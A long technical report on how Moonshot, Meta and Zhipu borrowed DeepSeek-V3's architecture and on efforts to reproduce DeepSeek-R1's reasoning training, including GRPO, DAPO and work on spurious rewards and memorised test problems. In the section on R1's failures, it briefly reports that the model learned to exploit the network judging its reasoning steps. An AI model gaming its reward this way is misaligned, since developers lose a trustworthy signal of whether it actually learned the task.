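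DeepSeek compared the bias method with a pure auxiliary loss on a model of 229 billion weights. The bias method scored higher on HumanEval, a programming test (46.3 against 40.2), and on GSM8K, a mathematics test (74.5 against 70.7), but about a point lower on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. In a smaller experiment, DeepSeek tried an auxiliary loss that balanced experts over a whole batch of texts instead of within each text. It matched the bias method's validation loss of 2.253, while the usual auxiliary loss reached 2.258. This suggests that the benefit comes from letting a single text use experts unevenly, so that experts can specialise by subject, a finding that rivals could learn only from the report.

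### Latent attention

V3's other main component is latent attention, which stores the compressed keys and values already compared with Llama 3.1's. One matrix compresses the token's vector h, and two further matrices can rebuild each head's key and value from the result:

c = W_down h,  k = W_K c,  v = W_V c

Storing a full 128-number key and a full 128-number value for each of V3's 128 attention heads would take 32,768 numbers per layer, about 57 times as many as V3 stores.

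The model does not even need to rebuild the keys while it generates text. A head scores an earlier token by multiplying its query q with that token's key, and the order of multiplication can change:

q · (W_K c) = (W_Kᵀ q) · c

The program transforms the query once and compares it directly with the compressed vectors. Rotary position encoding would prevent this, because it would put a different rotation between q and W_K for every pair of positions. DeepSeek therefore keeps position information in a separate small key that all the heads share.

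### What DeepSeek disclosed about the training

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 processors. The whole run took 2.788 million processor-hours, which DeepSeek prices at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per processor-hour. DeepSeek says this figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architecture, algorithms and data, so rivals can't use it to work out how much the design cost to develop.

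The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report describes the engineering in detail. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed compared with the usual 16 bits. Numbers this short cover a narrow range, so a single unusually large value can reduce the precision of all the values that share its scale. To limit this, DeepSeek gave each small group of numbers its own scale. It also found that the H800 GPU keeps only about 14 bits when it adds up 8-bit products, which produced errors of nearly 2% in one test. DeepSeek therefore moved the partial sums to more precise circuits after every 128 products. In trial runs on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of a 16-bit run.

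Sending tokens to experts on other machines was another obstacle, because it took about as long as the calculations themselves. DeepSeek's DualPipe schedule hides this delay by processing one group of tokens while another is in transit. The router also sends each token to at most four machines, because the links between machines carry less than a third as much data as the links inside them.

DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict two tokens at each position instead of one. In a test on a large trial model, the HumanEval score rose from 44.5 to 53.7. The module that predicts the second token can be removed after training, or it can draft tokens for the main model to check, which speeds up generation.

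The report gives much less detail about data. DeepSeek writes that it raised the proportion of mathematics and programming compared with its previous model, covered more languages and reduced redundancy. It does not list the sources, their proportions or the filters. It does explain how it produced the 1.5 million examples used for fine-tuning, including using an internal version of R1 to generate the reasoning examples. A reader could copy the learning-rate schedule exactly but would have to assemble their own corpus.

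### Why Moonshot kept the structure

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025. Shaowei Liu, an infrastructure engineer at the company, explained the design soon afterwards on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. Before training K2, Moonshot ran many small experiments with different architectures. None beat DeepSeek-V3's, and the best only tied with it. Moonshot chose not to change the architecture just to be different, since V3's was, in an English translation of Liu's post, "battle-tested at scale". K2 already had a new optimizer and a larger size, and Moonshot did not want to add a third risk. It also regarded V3's running costs as the most it could afford.

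Moonshot therefore kept V3's structure and adjusted the numbers. The comparison below comes mainly from Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025).

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 671 billion | 1.04 trillion |
| Weights active per token | 37 billion | 32.6 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Numbers representing each token | 7,168 | 7,168 |
| Inner width of each expert | 2,048 | 2,048 |
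| Experts to choose from, per layer | 256 | 384 |
| Experts chosen per token | 8 | 8 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |
| Layers without experts | 3 | 1 |

Moonshot raised the number of experts from V3's 256 to 384 because of its experiments on sparsity, which it defines as the total number of experts divided by the number chosen for each token. In small models with the same number of active weights, the loss fell each time the team added experts. To reach a given loss, a model with a sparsity of 8 needed 1.69 times as much computation as one with a sparsity of 48, and a model with a sparsity of 32 needed 1.15 times as much. V3's sparsity is 32 and K2's is 48, so by Moonshot's results the change saved about 13% of the training computation.

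The additional experts increased the resources needed to run K2, and Moonshot offset this by halving the number of attention heads from 128 to 64. In its tests, doubling the heads lowered the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2%. But with a text of 128,000 tokens, 128 heads would need 83% more computation than 64, and Moonshot wanted K2 to work as an agent on long tasks. Liu estimates that while K2 generates text, the extra experts add about 2.5 gigabytes of memory traffic per processor and halving the heads removes about 5. The smaller attention matrices also explain why K2 has fewer active weights than V3 although it is much larger.

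Moonshot could have taken all of this from DeepSeek's report, which lists every V3 value in the table. The experiments on sparsity and attention heads involved training new small models, and V3's weights were no use for that.

### Training settings that resemble V3's

The two companies' training settings are also close, although Liu mentions only the architecture.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
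| Optimizer | AdamW | MuonClip |
| Pretraining tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.5 trillion |
| Peak learning rate | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Point at which the rate begins to fall | 10 trillion tokens | 10 trillion tokens |
| Rate after the main decline | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Final rate | 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Full batch size | 63 million tokens | 67 million tokens |

So many similar values make coincidence less likely than it was for Yi, where only the peak learning rates matched Llama's. Moonshot also scaled MuonClip's updates to the typical size of AdamW's, which makes it reasonable to reuse learning rates chosen for AdamW. But Moonshot does not say it took the values from DeepSeek, and it cites an earlier paper by others for this type of schedule. If it did borrow the values, they would have come from DeepSeek's report, not the weights.

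Moonshot adopted only some of DeepSeek's engineering. Like DeepSeek, it recalculated some intermediate results to save memory, and it stored others as 8-bit numbers in groups of 128. It rejected DualPipe, which keeps two copies of the weights and would have taken too much memory for a model of over a trillion weights. It also rejected 8-bit multiplication, because it had seen a risk of worse results in a preliminary study.

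### What Moonshot had to supply

The new optimizer was the riskiest part of K2. AdamW, which DeepSeek used, adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Muon, an existing optimizer that Moonshot had already tried in its smaller Moonlight model, treats each weight matrix as a whole. It keeps a running sum M of recent gradients and then evens it out, so that the matrix changes by a similar amount in every direction and not mainly in the few directions where the gradients are strongest:

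M ← μM + G,  W ← W − η(O + λW)

Here G is the current gradient, O is the evened-out version of M, and μ and λ are constants. Moonshot had found that a model learns substantially more from the same data and computing power when trained with Muon instead of AdamW, which matters when good text is scarce.

At larger sizes, however, Muon became unstable. In a test with a 53-billion-weight model, the scores that attention heads give to tokens soon exceeded 1,000, and scores that large often lead to sudden jumps in the loss. A common remedy rescales each key before the head uses it. That does not work with the latent attention Moonshot took from DeepSeek, because the model never builds the full keys while it generates text. DeepSeek used AdamW, so it had no reason to publish another remedy.

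Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, acts on the weights instead. After each update, the program checks the largest score S that each head produced. If S is above a limit τ, which Moonshot set at 100, the program calculates

γ = τ / S

and multiplies the head's query and key matrices by the square root of γ. If a head reaches a score of 400, for example, γ is 0.25, so each matrix shrinks by half and the score falls to 100. The small position key needs different treatment because all heads share it, so the program leaves it alone and shrinks that part of the head's query by the full factor. MuonClip is Muon with this correction. In K2's run, the largest scores stayed at the limit for roughly the first 30% of training and then fell by themselves. Moonshot reports no jumps in the loss over all 15.5 trillion tokens.

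Moonshot also had to build its training corpus. To get more out of its best text, it had a language model rewrite passages section by section, in different styles and from different points of view, and then checked that the new versions kept the original meaning. It tested the method on an early K2 checkpoint with SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. The checkpoint scored 23.76 after training on the original text ten times and 28.94 after training once on ten rewritten versions. Moonshot also rewrote mathematical documents in the style of study notes and translated others into English. It described these methods in its report but did not publish the resulting text.

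Moonshot developed Kimi K2's post-training separately from V3. It collected more than 3,000 real software tools, generated over 20,000 artificial ones, and simulated users who asked agents to complete tasks using these tools. Another model graded the attempts, and the team kept only the successful ones. For programming tasks, the team ran real code in more than 10,000 isolated environments at a time.

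K2 solved 65.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models fix real software. DeepSeek had reported 42.0% for V3, although the two teams ran the test differently. K2 borrowed V3's architecture, but its weights were new and trained on a new corpus.

### How DeepSeek influenced Llama 4

Meta had much more money and computing power than Moonshot, and it paid close attention to DeepSeek. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) relayed a report by The Information that Meta had set up four "war rooms" of engineers to study how DeepSeek built its models. One of Meta's infrastructure directors had reportedly told colleagues that DeepSeek's latest model might outperform the next Llama.

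In CNBC's *Meta's AI spending spree is Wall Street's focus in second-quarter earnings* (2025), which Siegler quotes in *Meta's 'MoE' Mistake*, unnamed sources say that the success of DeepSeek's R1, which shares V3's architecture, led Meta to reconsider Llama's design. Executives thought they now had a clearer idea of how to build an efficient mixture of experts. Some staff wanted Llama 4 to remain a dense model, which outside developers find easier to adapt, but Meta chose a mixture of experts "due in part to DeepSeek's innovations".

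Meta had little time for a complete redesign. It released the two smaller Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on 5 April 2025, about ten weeks after the reports of the war rooms. The largest, Behemoth, had 288 billion active weights and, according to Lockwood's *Llama 4*, was trained on over 30 trillion tokens using 32,000 processors. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight per token, so the run needed about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. If each processor managed 400 trillion operations per second, that would have taken about seven weeks. Meta probably had work on a mixture of experts well under way by January, and DeepSeek's example may have done more to settle an internal argument than to supply a plan.

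In its launch announcement, quoted in Willison's *llama 4*, Meta claimed that Maverick achieved results comparable to V3's on reasoning and coding with less than half the active weights. Shortly before the release, Huang reported in *Meta Nears Release of New AI Model After Performance Hiccups* that Meta had postponed Llama 4 at least twice, partly because it scored lower on reasoning and mathematics than the company had hoped. Meta never released Behemoth.

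### SemiAnalysis's diagnosis of Behemoth

In the SemiAnalysis article *Meta Superintelligence*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025), who are outside analysts, say they believe the failure had four causes. The first two concern the architecture.

Behemoth used chunked attention, which cuts a text into blocks of fixed length. In most layers a token can use only earlier tokens in its own block, so the first token of each block has no context there. This saves memory, and a few layers that cover the whole text recover some of the lost context. Patel and colleagues think those layers were not enough for a reasoning model, whose chains of thought often run past the end of a block. They add that Meta lacked the long-text tests that would have revealed the problem.

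The second cause was the routing. In DeepSeek-V3, each token goes to the experts that score highest for it. Behemoth at first used expert-choice routing, a method from Google in which each expert takes the tokens that score highest for that expert. If a batch has T tokens, the layer has E experts, and each token should get K experts on average, every expert takes

N = K · T / E

tokens. With 128,000 tokens, 16 experts and K = 1, that is 8,000 tokens each. The load is perfectly even and needs no penalty or bias, but some tokens get several experts and others get none. The method also fits badly with generating text, when the model handles one new token per conversation and each expert has very few tokens to choose from. Meta switched to token-choice routing partway through the run. Patel and colleagues describe such a switch as normal for models of this type, but they believe that it left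 Behemoth clearly worse than a model trained with token choice from the start.

Meta also changed its data during the run, moving from public web collections to pages from its own crawler. Its staff struggled to clean and deduplicate the new text because they had never tested their process at that scale. Finally, Patel and colleagues blame the management of the research. Teams pursued competing ideas, nobody decided between them, and some architectural choices went into the model without proper small-scale tests.

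Behemoth resembled V3 only in broad outline.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 4 Behemoth |
|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 671 billion | 2 trillion |
| Weights active per token | 37 billion (5.5%) | 288 billion (14%) |
| Experts to choose from | 256 | 16 |
| Routing | Tokens choose experts | Experts choose tokens, then the reverse |
| Attention | Latent, over the whole text | Chunked, with some layers over the whole text |

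If the diagnosis is right, both architectural faults arose where Meta did something different from DeepSeek. Llama 4 therefore shows how little a rival gains from the general idea of a mixture of experts, which was years old by then, but it does not show that a faithful copy of V3 can fail. DeepSeek's report describes a tested way to balance the load while tokens choose their experts, which could have helped Meta with the routing. It could not have helped Meta clean the crawler's pages or decide between competing research teams.

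### GLM-5 and the problem with Muon

*GLM-5* (February 2026), from the Chinese company Zhipu AI with Tsinghua University, describes another model based on V3's design. GLM-5 has 744 billion weights, 40 billion of them active, and 256 experts. Its predecessor, GLM-4.5, was already a mixture of experts, but for GLM-5 Zhipu adopted latent attention and then a newer DeepSeek method for long texts.

Zhipu also trained with Muon, and at first V3's latent attention did worse than expected. In Zhipu's tests, it scored 48.9 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, compared with 53.3 for ordinary grouped-query attention. Zhipu traced the gap to Muon evening out each update over all the heads at once. Applying Muon to each head separately, which Zhipu calls Muon Split, raised the score to 51.8. Zhipu describes the two kinds of attention as equal after this change, though its figures still show a small gap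 on some tests. Muon Split also kept the attention scores stable, so GLM-5 didn't need Moonshot's clipping. Moonshot's later Kimi K3 uses a "Per-Head Muon" that sounds very similar, although the two companies may have found the idea independently.

Zhipu also changed the number of attention heads. DeepSeek had chosen V3's 128 heads to suit the H800, and Zhipu considered that number wrong for other hardware. It used a third fewer heads and made each one larger, which kept training compute the same and reduced the compute needed to generate text. Moonshot and Zhipu both kept latent attention but rejected DeepSeek's head count, each after its own experiments.

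The newer method is DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which DeepSeek introduced in an experimental successor to V3. A small network called the indexer quickly scores all the earlier tokens, and the main attention then processes only the highest-scoring ones. Developers can add this method to an already trained model. Zhipu added it to its own base model, first training the indexer in a 1,000-step warm-up and then training the whole model on another 20 billion tokens. That was about 2% of the 944 billion tokens DeepSeek had used for its own conversion.

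DeepSeek's weights helped Zhipu with one measurement. GLM-5 borrows from V3 a module that drafts several tokens for the main model to check, but Zhipu changed how the module is trained. To see whether the changes helped, Zhipu compared GLM-5 with DeepSeek-V3.2 on a private set of prompts. GLM-5 averaged 2.76 accepted tokens per check, and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 2.55. Zhipu needed the released weights for this test because a paid API does not normally let customers control the drafting.

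### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot kept K2's dimensions for Kimi K2.5. The model card, *Kimi-K2.5*, lists the same 61 layers, 384 experts and 64 heads. Moonshot moved much further from V3 with Kimi K3 in July 2026. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes K3 as essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, a 48-billion-weight model that Moonshot had released the year before.

K3 uses Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention, in 69 of its 93 layers. Linear attention keeps a fixed-size running summary instead of a key and a value for every earlier token, so its computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than the square of the length. Because the summary loses detail, the other 24 layers use latent attention, with an added gate, to attend to the whole text. According to SemiAnalysis, these are every fourth layer and the last one.

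Moonshot changed the experts too, with K3 compressing each token from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before passing it to the chosen experts. Raschka identifies this as the design Nvidia used in Nemotron 3 Ultra, so V3 was no longer the only open model whose ideas appeared in Moonshot's work. Moonshot also replaced V3's load-balancing method. Moonshot says its new method calculates the allocation directly from the distribution of the router's scores, so it needs neither gradual updates nor a sensitive setting like DeepSeek's γ.

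K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, uses another DeepSeek component. Raschka reports that Moonshot kept the 69 linear layers and replaced all 24 latent-attention layers with a gated version of DeepSeek Sparse Attention. For each new token, an indexer selects up to 2,048 earlier positions for these layers to read. In a text of a million tokens, that is about 0.2% of what the same layers in K3 would read. Zhipu's experience suggests that a company can add such an indexer to its own model. Moonshot needed a description of how the indexer works and how to train it, but it didn't need DeepSeek's weights.

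K3 does offer an example of architecture research that required downloading the weights. Its attention residuals let each layer decide how much to draw on the outputs of earlier parts of the network. According to Raschka, they add about 4% to training computation and bring a small but consistent improvement. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), which proposes a more compact version, analyzes the 186 active vectors that control these decisions in K3, whose values exist only in the weights. Researchers could have trained small models with attention residuals from Moonshot's description alone, but they needed the weights to find out how a model of 2.8 trillion weights had come to use them.

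### Working weights as proof that a design works

Rivals took most of DeepSeek's ideas from its papers, but Liu's explanation points to a separate benefit of the weights. A working model proves that its design succeeds at full size, which could spare rivals some expensive failed experiments. Pretraining V3 took 2.66 million processor-hours, or $5.3 million at DeepSeek's assumed price, and a company that tried an unproven design at that size would risk a similar amount each time. Small trials reduce the risk, but some faults appear only as models grow, as Moonshot discovered with Muon.

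Rivals might not have needed the weights to learn that V3's design worked. If DeepSeek had published the same report but only sold access to the model, they would still have known every dimension and could have tested the model's answers. But they would have had to trust DeepSeek that the model they were testing was the one in the report. With the weights, anyone can confirm that a network with 256 experts per layer and latent attention gets the reported scores. This makes the claims about architecture more credible, which matters most when the developer has no long track record. The weights do little to support the claims about training, because no one can use them to confirm how many processor-hours the run took or that DeepSeek never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint.

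V3 demonstrated 8-bit training as much as latent attention, but after its own tests Moonshot adopted only latent attention. V3's results also apply only to the combination of techniques that DeepSeek used. Latent attention worked well with the AdamW optimizer, but it caused trouble for both Moonshot and Zhipu when they used Muon. Liu warns that the best settings depend on the processor and tells readers "don't copy-paste blindly".

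Moonshot still tested many alternatives before settling on V3's structure for Kimi K2. Some matched it in small-scale tests, but only V3's structure had already worked at full size, so Moonshot chose it. That removed one risk from an expensive training run that already had two others. This helped, but nobody can say how much, because nobody knows whether the other designs would have failed.

A paper that reports failed experiments can do more than a working model to help other companies avoid repeating them. Before choosing DeepSeek Sparse Attention for GLM-5, Zhipu tested several other ways to reduce the computation attention needs, using a model with 9 billion weights. One of them, which limited every second layer to nearby tokens, lost 30 points on a long-text test at 128,000 tokens, even after further training on 190 billion tokens. Other companies can avoid this mistake because Zhipu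 published the result. They could not have learned it from GLM-5's weights, which contain only the method Zhipu kept.

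## DeepSeek-R1: attempts to reproduce its reasoning training

In January 2025, a month after V3, DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI had introduced the first such model, o1, in September 2024 but kept its training method secret. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems and o1 79.2%. R1 started from V3's base model, so its reasoning ability came mostly from post-training, which DeepSeek described in the *DeepSeek-R1* paper. Within two months, several groups had tried to reproduce the result, and their reports show how much of the method a skilled team could learn from the paper.

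### What DeepSeek published and what it withheld

DeepSeek released R1's weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. It also released R1-Zero, an experimental version, and six smaller distilled models based on Qwen and Llama.

R1-Zero is the simpler experiment. DeepSeek gave V3's base model questions whose answers a program could check, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks, and rewarded it for correct answers without supplying examples of good reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer, and words such as "wait", "check" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common.

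R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages. It first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples, which gave an AIME score of only 59.0%. Reinforcement learning on reasoning questions raised the score to 74.0%. DeepSeek then generated about 600,000 correct reasoning answers, added 200,000 examples of other tasks, and fine-tuned again, which raised it to 78.1%. A last round of reinforcement learning, which also covered general requests, produced the final model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, later updated to include R1) explains that general requests came last because their rewards come from neural networks that predict human preferences, which training can use safely only once the reasoning skills are solid.

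DeepSeek also reported two failures. It tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning, but it was hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct, and the model learned to exploit the network that did the judging. It also tried the kind of tree search that had worked for the board game Go, but text offers far more possible continuations than a Go position, and DeepSeek could not train a network to guide the search reliably.

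DeepSeek withheld the training questions, the 800,000 examples and the training code. The first edition of the paper also left out basic settings such as the learning rate and the number of answers the model wrote for each question. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) supplied many of these settings in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed version that *Nature* published in September 2025. The expanded edition of *DeepSeek-R1* adds the size of each set of questions (26,000 in mathematics, for example) and the cost of training. R1 and R1-Zero together took 147,000 processor-hours, or $294,000 at DeepSeek's assumed price, on top of the $5.6 million for V3. But Guo and colleagues released only samples of the data, so readers still could not rerun the training.

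### Group relative policy optimization

DeepSeek published its reinforcement-learning algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in a February 2024 paper on an earlier mathematics model, so rivals did not have to learn it from R1.

Training proceeds in rounds. The model first writes a group of G answers to each question. For R1, G was 16. A program gives each answer a reward r, which in the simplest case is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. (DeepSeek also gave a reward for using the right format.) The program then calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

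A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards in the group vary. Finally, the training program raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative advantage.

The table works this out for a group of four answers.

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
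| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

A correct answer to a hard question counts for more than a correct answer to an easy one. When all four rewards are equal, each equals the group's average, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. Software usually avoids this by adding a tiny number to the denominator, which makes every advantage zero. The model then learns nothing from the question, whether its answers were all right or all wrong.

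The full objective also limits how far the model can move in one round. Let ρ be the probability of an answer under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Training maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · D

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With the usual setting of ε = 0.2, raising a good answer's probability beyond 1.2 times its previous value brings no further gain. The last term is a penalty, in which D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy and β sets the penalty's weight.

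GRPO derives from an older algorithm, PPO, which needs a second network to estimate how well each unfinished answer will turn out. GRPO saves a lot of memory by doing without this network, which is usually about as large as the model itself. But GRPO may not train better models. When DeepSeek compared the two algorithms on a model with 16 billion weights, PPO did considerably worse with the setting λ at its common default of 0.95, but nearly matched GRPO when DeepSeek raised λ to 1.

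### Open R1 and Open-Reasoner-Zero

The same month, Hugging Face started Open R1, a project that *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as a "fully open reproduction" of R1. Few groups could afford to train a model the size of V3, so others tried to reproduce a smaller experiment that DeepSeek had also reported. DeepSeek had applied R1-Zero's method to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight base model from Alibaba, and reached 47.0% on AIME 2024. Anyone could download the same base model and try to match that score.

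Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained a model that beat DeepSeek's on AIME 2024, the mathematics test MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, with a tenth of the training steps. They did this without GRPO, the part of R1's method that *DeepSeek-R1* describes most exactly. Instead, they used plain PPO with λ = 1, the setting that DeepSeek later said had improved PPO's poor results in its own test, and left out the penalty for diverging from a reference copy of the model. They released their code, settings, data and weights.

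### How DAPO went from 30 to 50

The most informative reproduction is *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company ByteDance and Tsinghua University. *DAPO* reports that the team's first attempt, which followed the GRPO formula, scored only 30% on AIME 2024. The team noted that other groups had had similar trouble, and they suspected that DeepSeek had left out critical details. They then made the following changes one at a time, each on top of the last.

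| Version | AIME 2024 score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 | 6 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 | 2 |
| Penalise very long answers gradually | 41 | 3 |
| Give every token equal weight | 42 | 1 |
| Replace questions whose rewards are all equal | 50 | 8 |
| DeepSeek's run on the same base model | 47 | |

Yu and colleagues count the two changes to the treatment of long answers as one, which makes four changes in total.

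Training has to cut answers off at some maximum length, and by default an unfinished answer is marked wrong. This punishes sound reasoning that only needed more room. Yu's team first left unfinished answers out of the update. It then added a length penalty that rises linearly from zero at 16,384 tokens to one point at 20,480. The two steps added nine points to the AIME score.

The upper clipping limit caused a less obvious problem by slowing the growth of unlikely tokens. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round before clipping takes effect. Clipping never holds back a token with a probability of 0.9, because its limit is 1.08 and no probability can exceed 1. Training therefore reinforced the model's usual choices much faster than unusual ones, and before long the answers to some questions were nearly identical. Yu's team raised the upper limit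 from 1.2 to 1.28 and kept the lower one at 0.8. If the rare token rose by the maximum in each of ten rounds, its probability would reach about 0.06 under the old limit and 0.12 under the new one.

Giving every token equal weight corrects a bias against long answers. Plain GRPO averages over the tokens within each answer before averaging over answers, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts only a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. The model therefore learned too little from both good long answers and long stretches of gibberish. The correction added only one point, but Yu's team kept it because it made training more stable.

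The largest single gain came from discarding questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. All 16 answers to such a question earned the same reward, so the question contributed nothing to the update. Questions with 16 correct answers became more common as the model improved. Yu's team kept sampling until the batch contained 512 questions with both right and wrong answers. The extra sampling took little time, because the length of each round depends mainly on the few longest answers.

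The individual gains are less certain than they appear in the table. Yu's team added the changes in one fixed order, and a change added early might have helped more or less if added late. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The team averaged 32 attempts at every problem, which removes much of the luck, but the 3-point lead over DeepSeek still amounts to about one problem. The 20-point rise from plain GRPO is much too large to dismiss this way.

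### Reaching DeepSeek's score by a different route

DeepSeek published the settings for its 32-billion-weight run later, which makes it possible to compare them with DAPO's.

| | DeepSeek's run | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Answers per question | 16 | 16 |
| Answers generated per round | 8,192 | 8,192 |
| Answers per update | 512 | 512 |
| Learning rate | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Longest answer allowed | 32,768 tokens | 20,480 tokens |
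| Penalty for drifting (β) | 0.001 | None |
| Training questions | Mathematics, programming and science | 17,000 in mathematics |
| Updates | More than 10,000 | About half as many |

The batches are the same size, so it is fair to compare the number of updates, but the training questions differ more. Every AIME answer is a whole number, and Yu's team had a language model rewrite its training questions so that their answers were whole numbers too. This made the answers easier to mark but also made the training more like the test. DeepSeek's model had to learn programming and science as well, so DAPO's small lead does not show that its algorithm is better.

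DeepSeek had run into some of the same problems and solved them differently. Guo and colleagues report that they set the clipping parameter ε to 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning. This was 50 times the usual value and let an answer's probability rise to 11 times its old level before clipping took effect. They warn that a low value stops the model from learning from many tokens, while a high one can make training unstable. *DeepSeek-R1* credits the engineer Zhibin Gou with proposing a large value. Yu's team had learned from its own failed runs that the usual value was too low, six months before DeepSeek disclosed its setting, but raised it much less.

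The two teams also agreed that the model has to move far from its starting point during a long training run. Yu's team dropped the drift penalty for this reason, while DeepSeek kept it but replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. DeepSeek also allowed longer answers, so it probably cut off fewer of them. When it doubled the limit for R1-Zero from 32,768 tokens to 65,536 late in training, accuracy jumped. The change that helped Yu's team most was DAPO's method of replacing questions whose answers all earned the same reward, and neither edition of DeepSeek's paper describes anything like it.

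Yu's team therefore matched DeepSeek's result without recovering its training recipe. The team took from DeepSeek the general method, the knowledge that it worked on this base model, and a score to aim for. The score was useful because a team that had reached 30% without knowing about DeepSeek's 47% might have concluded that a model of this size could do no better.

### Distillation did better than reinforcement learning

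DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning to test whether a smaller model could learn to reason as well this way as through distillation. It also fine-tuned the same base model on the 800,000 examples from R1's training, without reinforcement learning.

| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
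| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

Distillation outperformed reinforcement learning on every test, including by 25.6 points on AIME 2024. DAPO closed only three points of that gap. Distillation also took less work. In the reinforcement-learning run, the model wrote more than five million answers (512 for each of over 10,000 updates), and most were used for only one update. The distilled model went through its 800,000 examples two or three times.

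DeepSeek's trials with small models suggest an explanation. Before moving to larger models, it tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The method worked on models with 32 billion weights or more. Reinforcement learning can only reward good reasoning that a model already produces occasionally, and a small model may produce too little of it. A model trained on R1's answers does not have to discover the reasoning itself.

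Distillation is less useful to a company that wants to build a successor. DeepSeek's student model scored 72.6%, below R1's 79.8%. Further training can sometimes make a student outperform its teacher, but it requires a method such as reinforcement learning. DeepSeek similarly wrote that further progress may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### Random rewards and memorised tests

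Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO both started from Qwen2.5, whose training data Alibaba has not published. If that data contained the test problems, some of the improvement could come from recall instead of reasoning.

The doubts grew in June 2025 with *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao, Li and colleagues. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a smaller Qwen model specialised in mathematics, with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that random rewards raised the model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Almost three-quarters of the improvement therefore did not depend on marking the answers correctly. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little from random rewards or got worse. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than Qwen2.5, the gains from random rewards largely disappeared.

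Random rewards should push each token's probability up as often as down, so it is surprising that they have any effect. One explanation is that clipping upsets this balance. Once a token's probability has passed the upper limit, the formula ignores further pushes upward but still applies pushes downward. Below the lower limit, it does the opposite. For most tokens the two effects roughly cancel out. But a token that starts with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never pass because a probability can't exceed 1. It can still fall below its lower limit of 0.68, where only upward pushes apply. On balance, training strengthens whatever the model already strongly prefers. Yu's team had noticed the same asymmetry in its own runs.

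Shao's team thought that random rewards strengthened Qwen's habit of working through problems in the style of code. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argued that the rewards strengthened its recall of memorised answers. Wu's team gave models the first part of a test problem and checked whether they completed it word for word. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It reproduced the rest of the problem exactly, including the number 2²⁴, and then solved it. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different problem. The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of a problem exactly after seeing the first 60%.

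| Test | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
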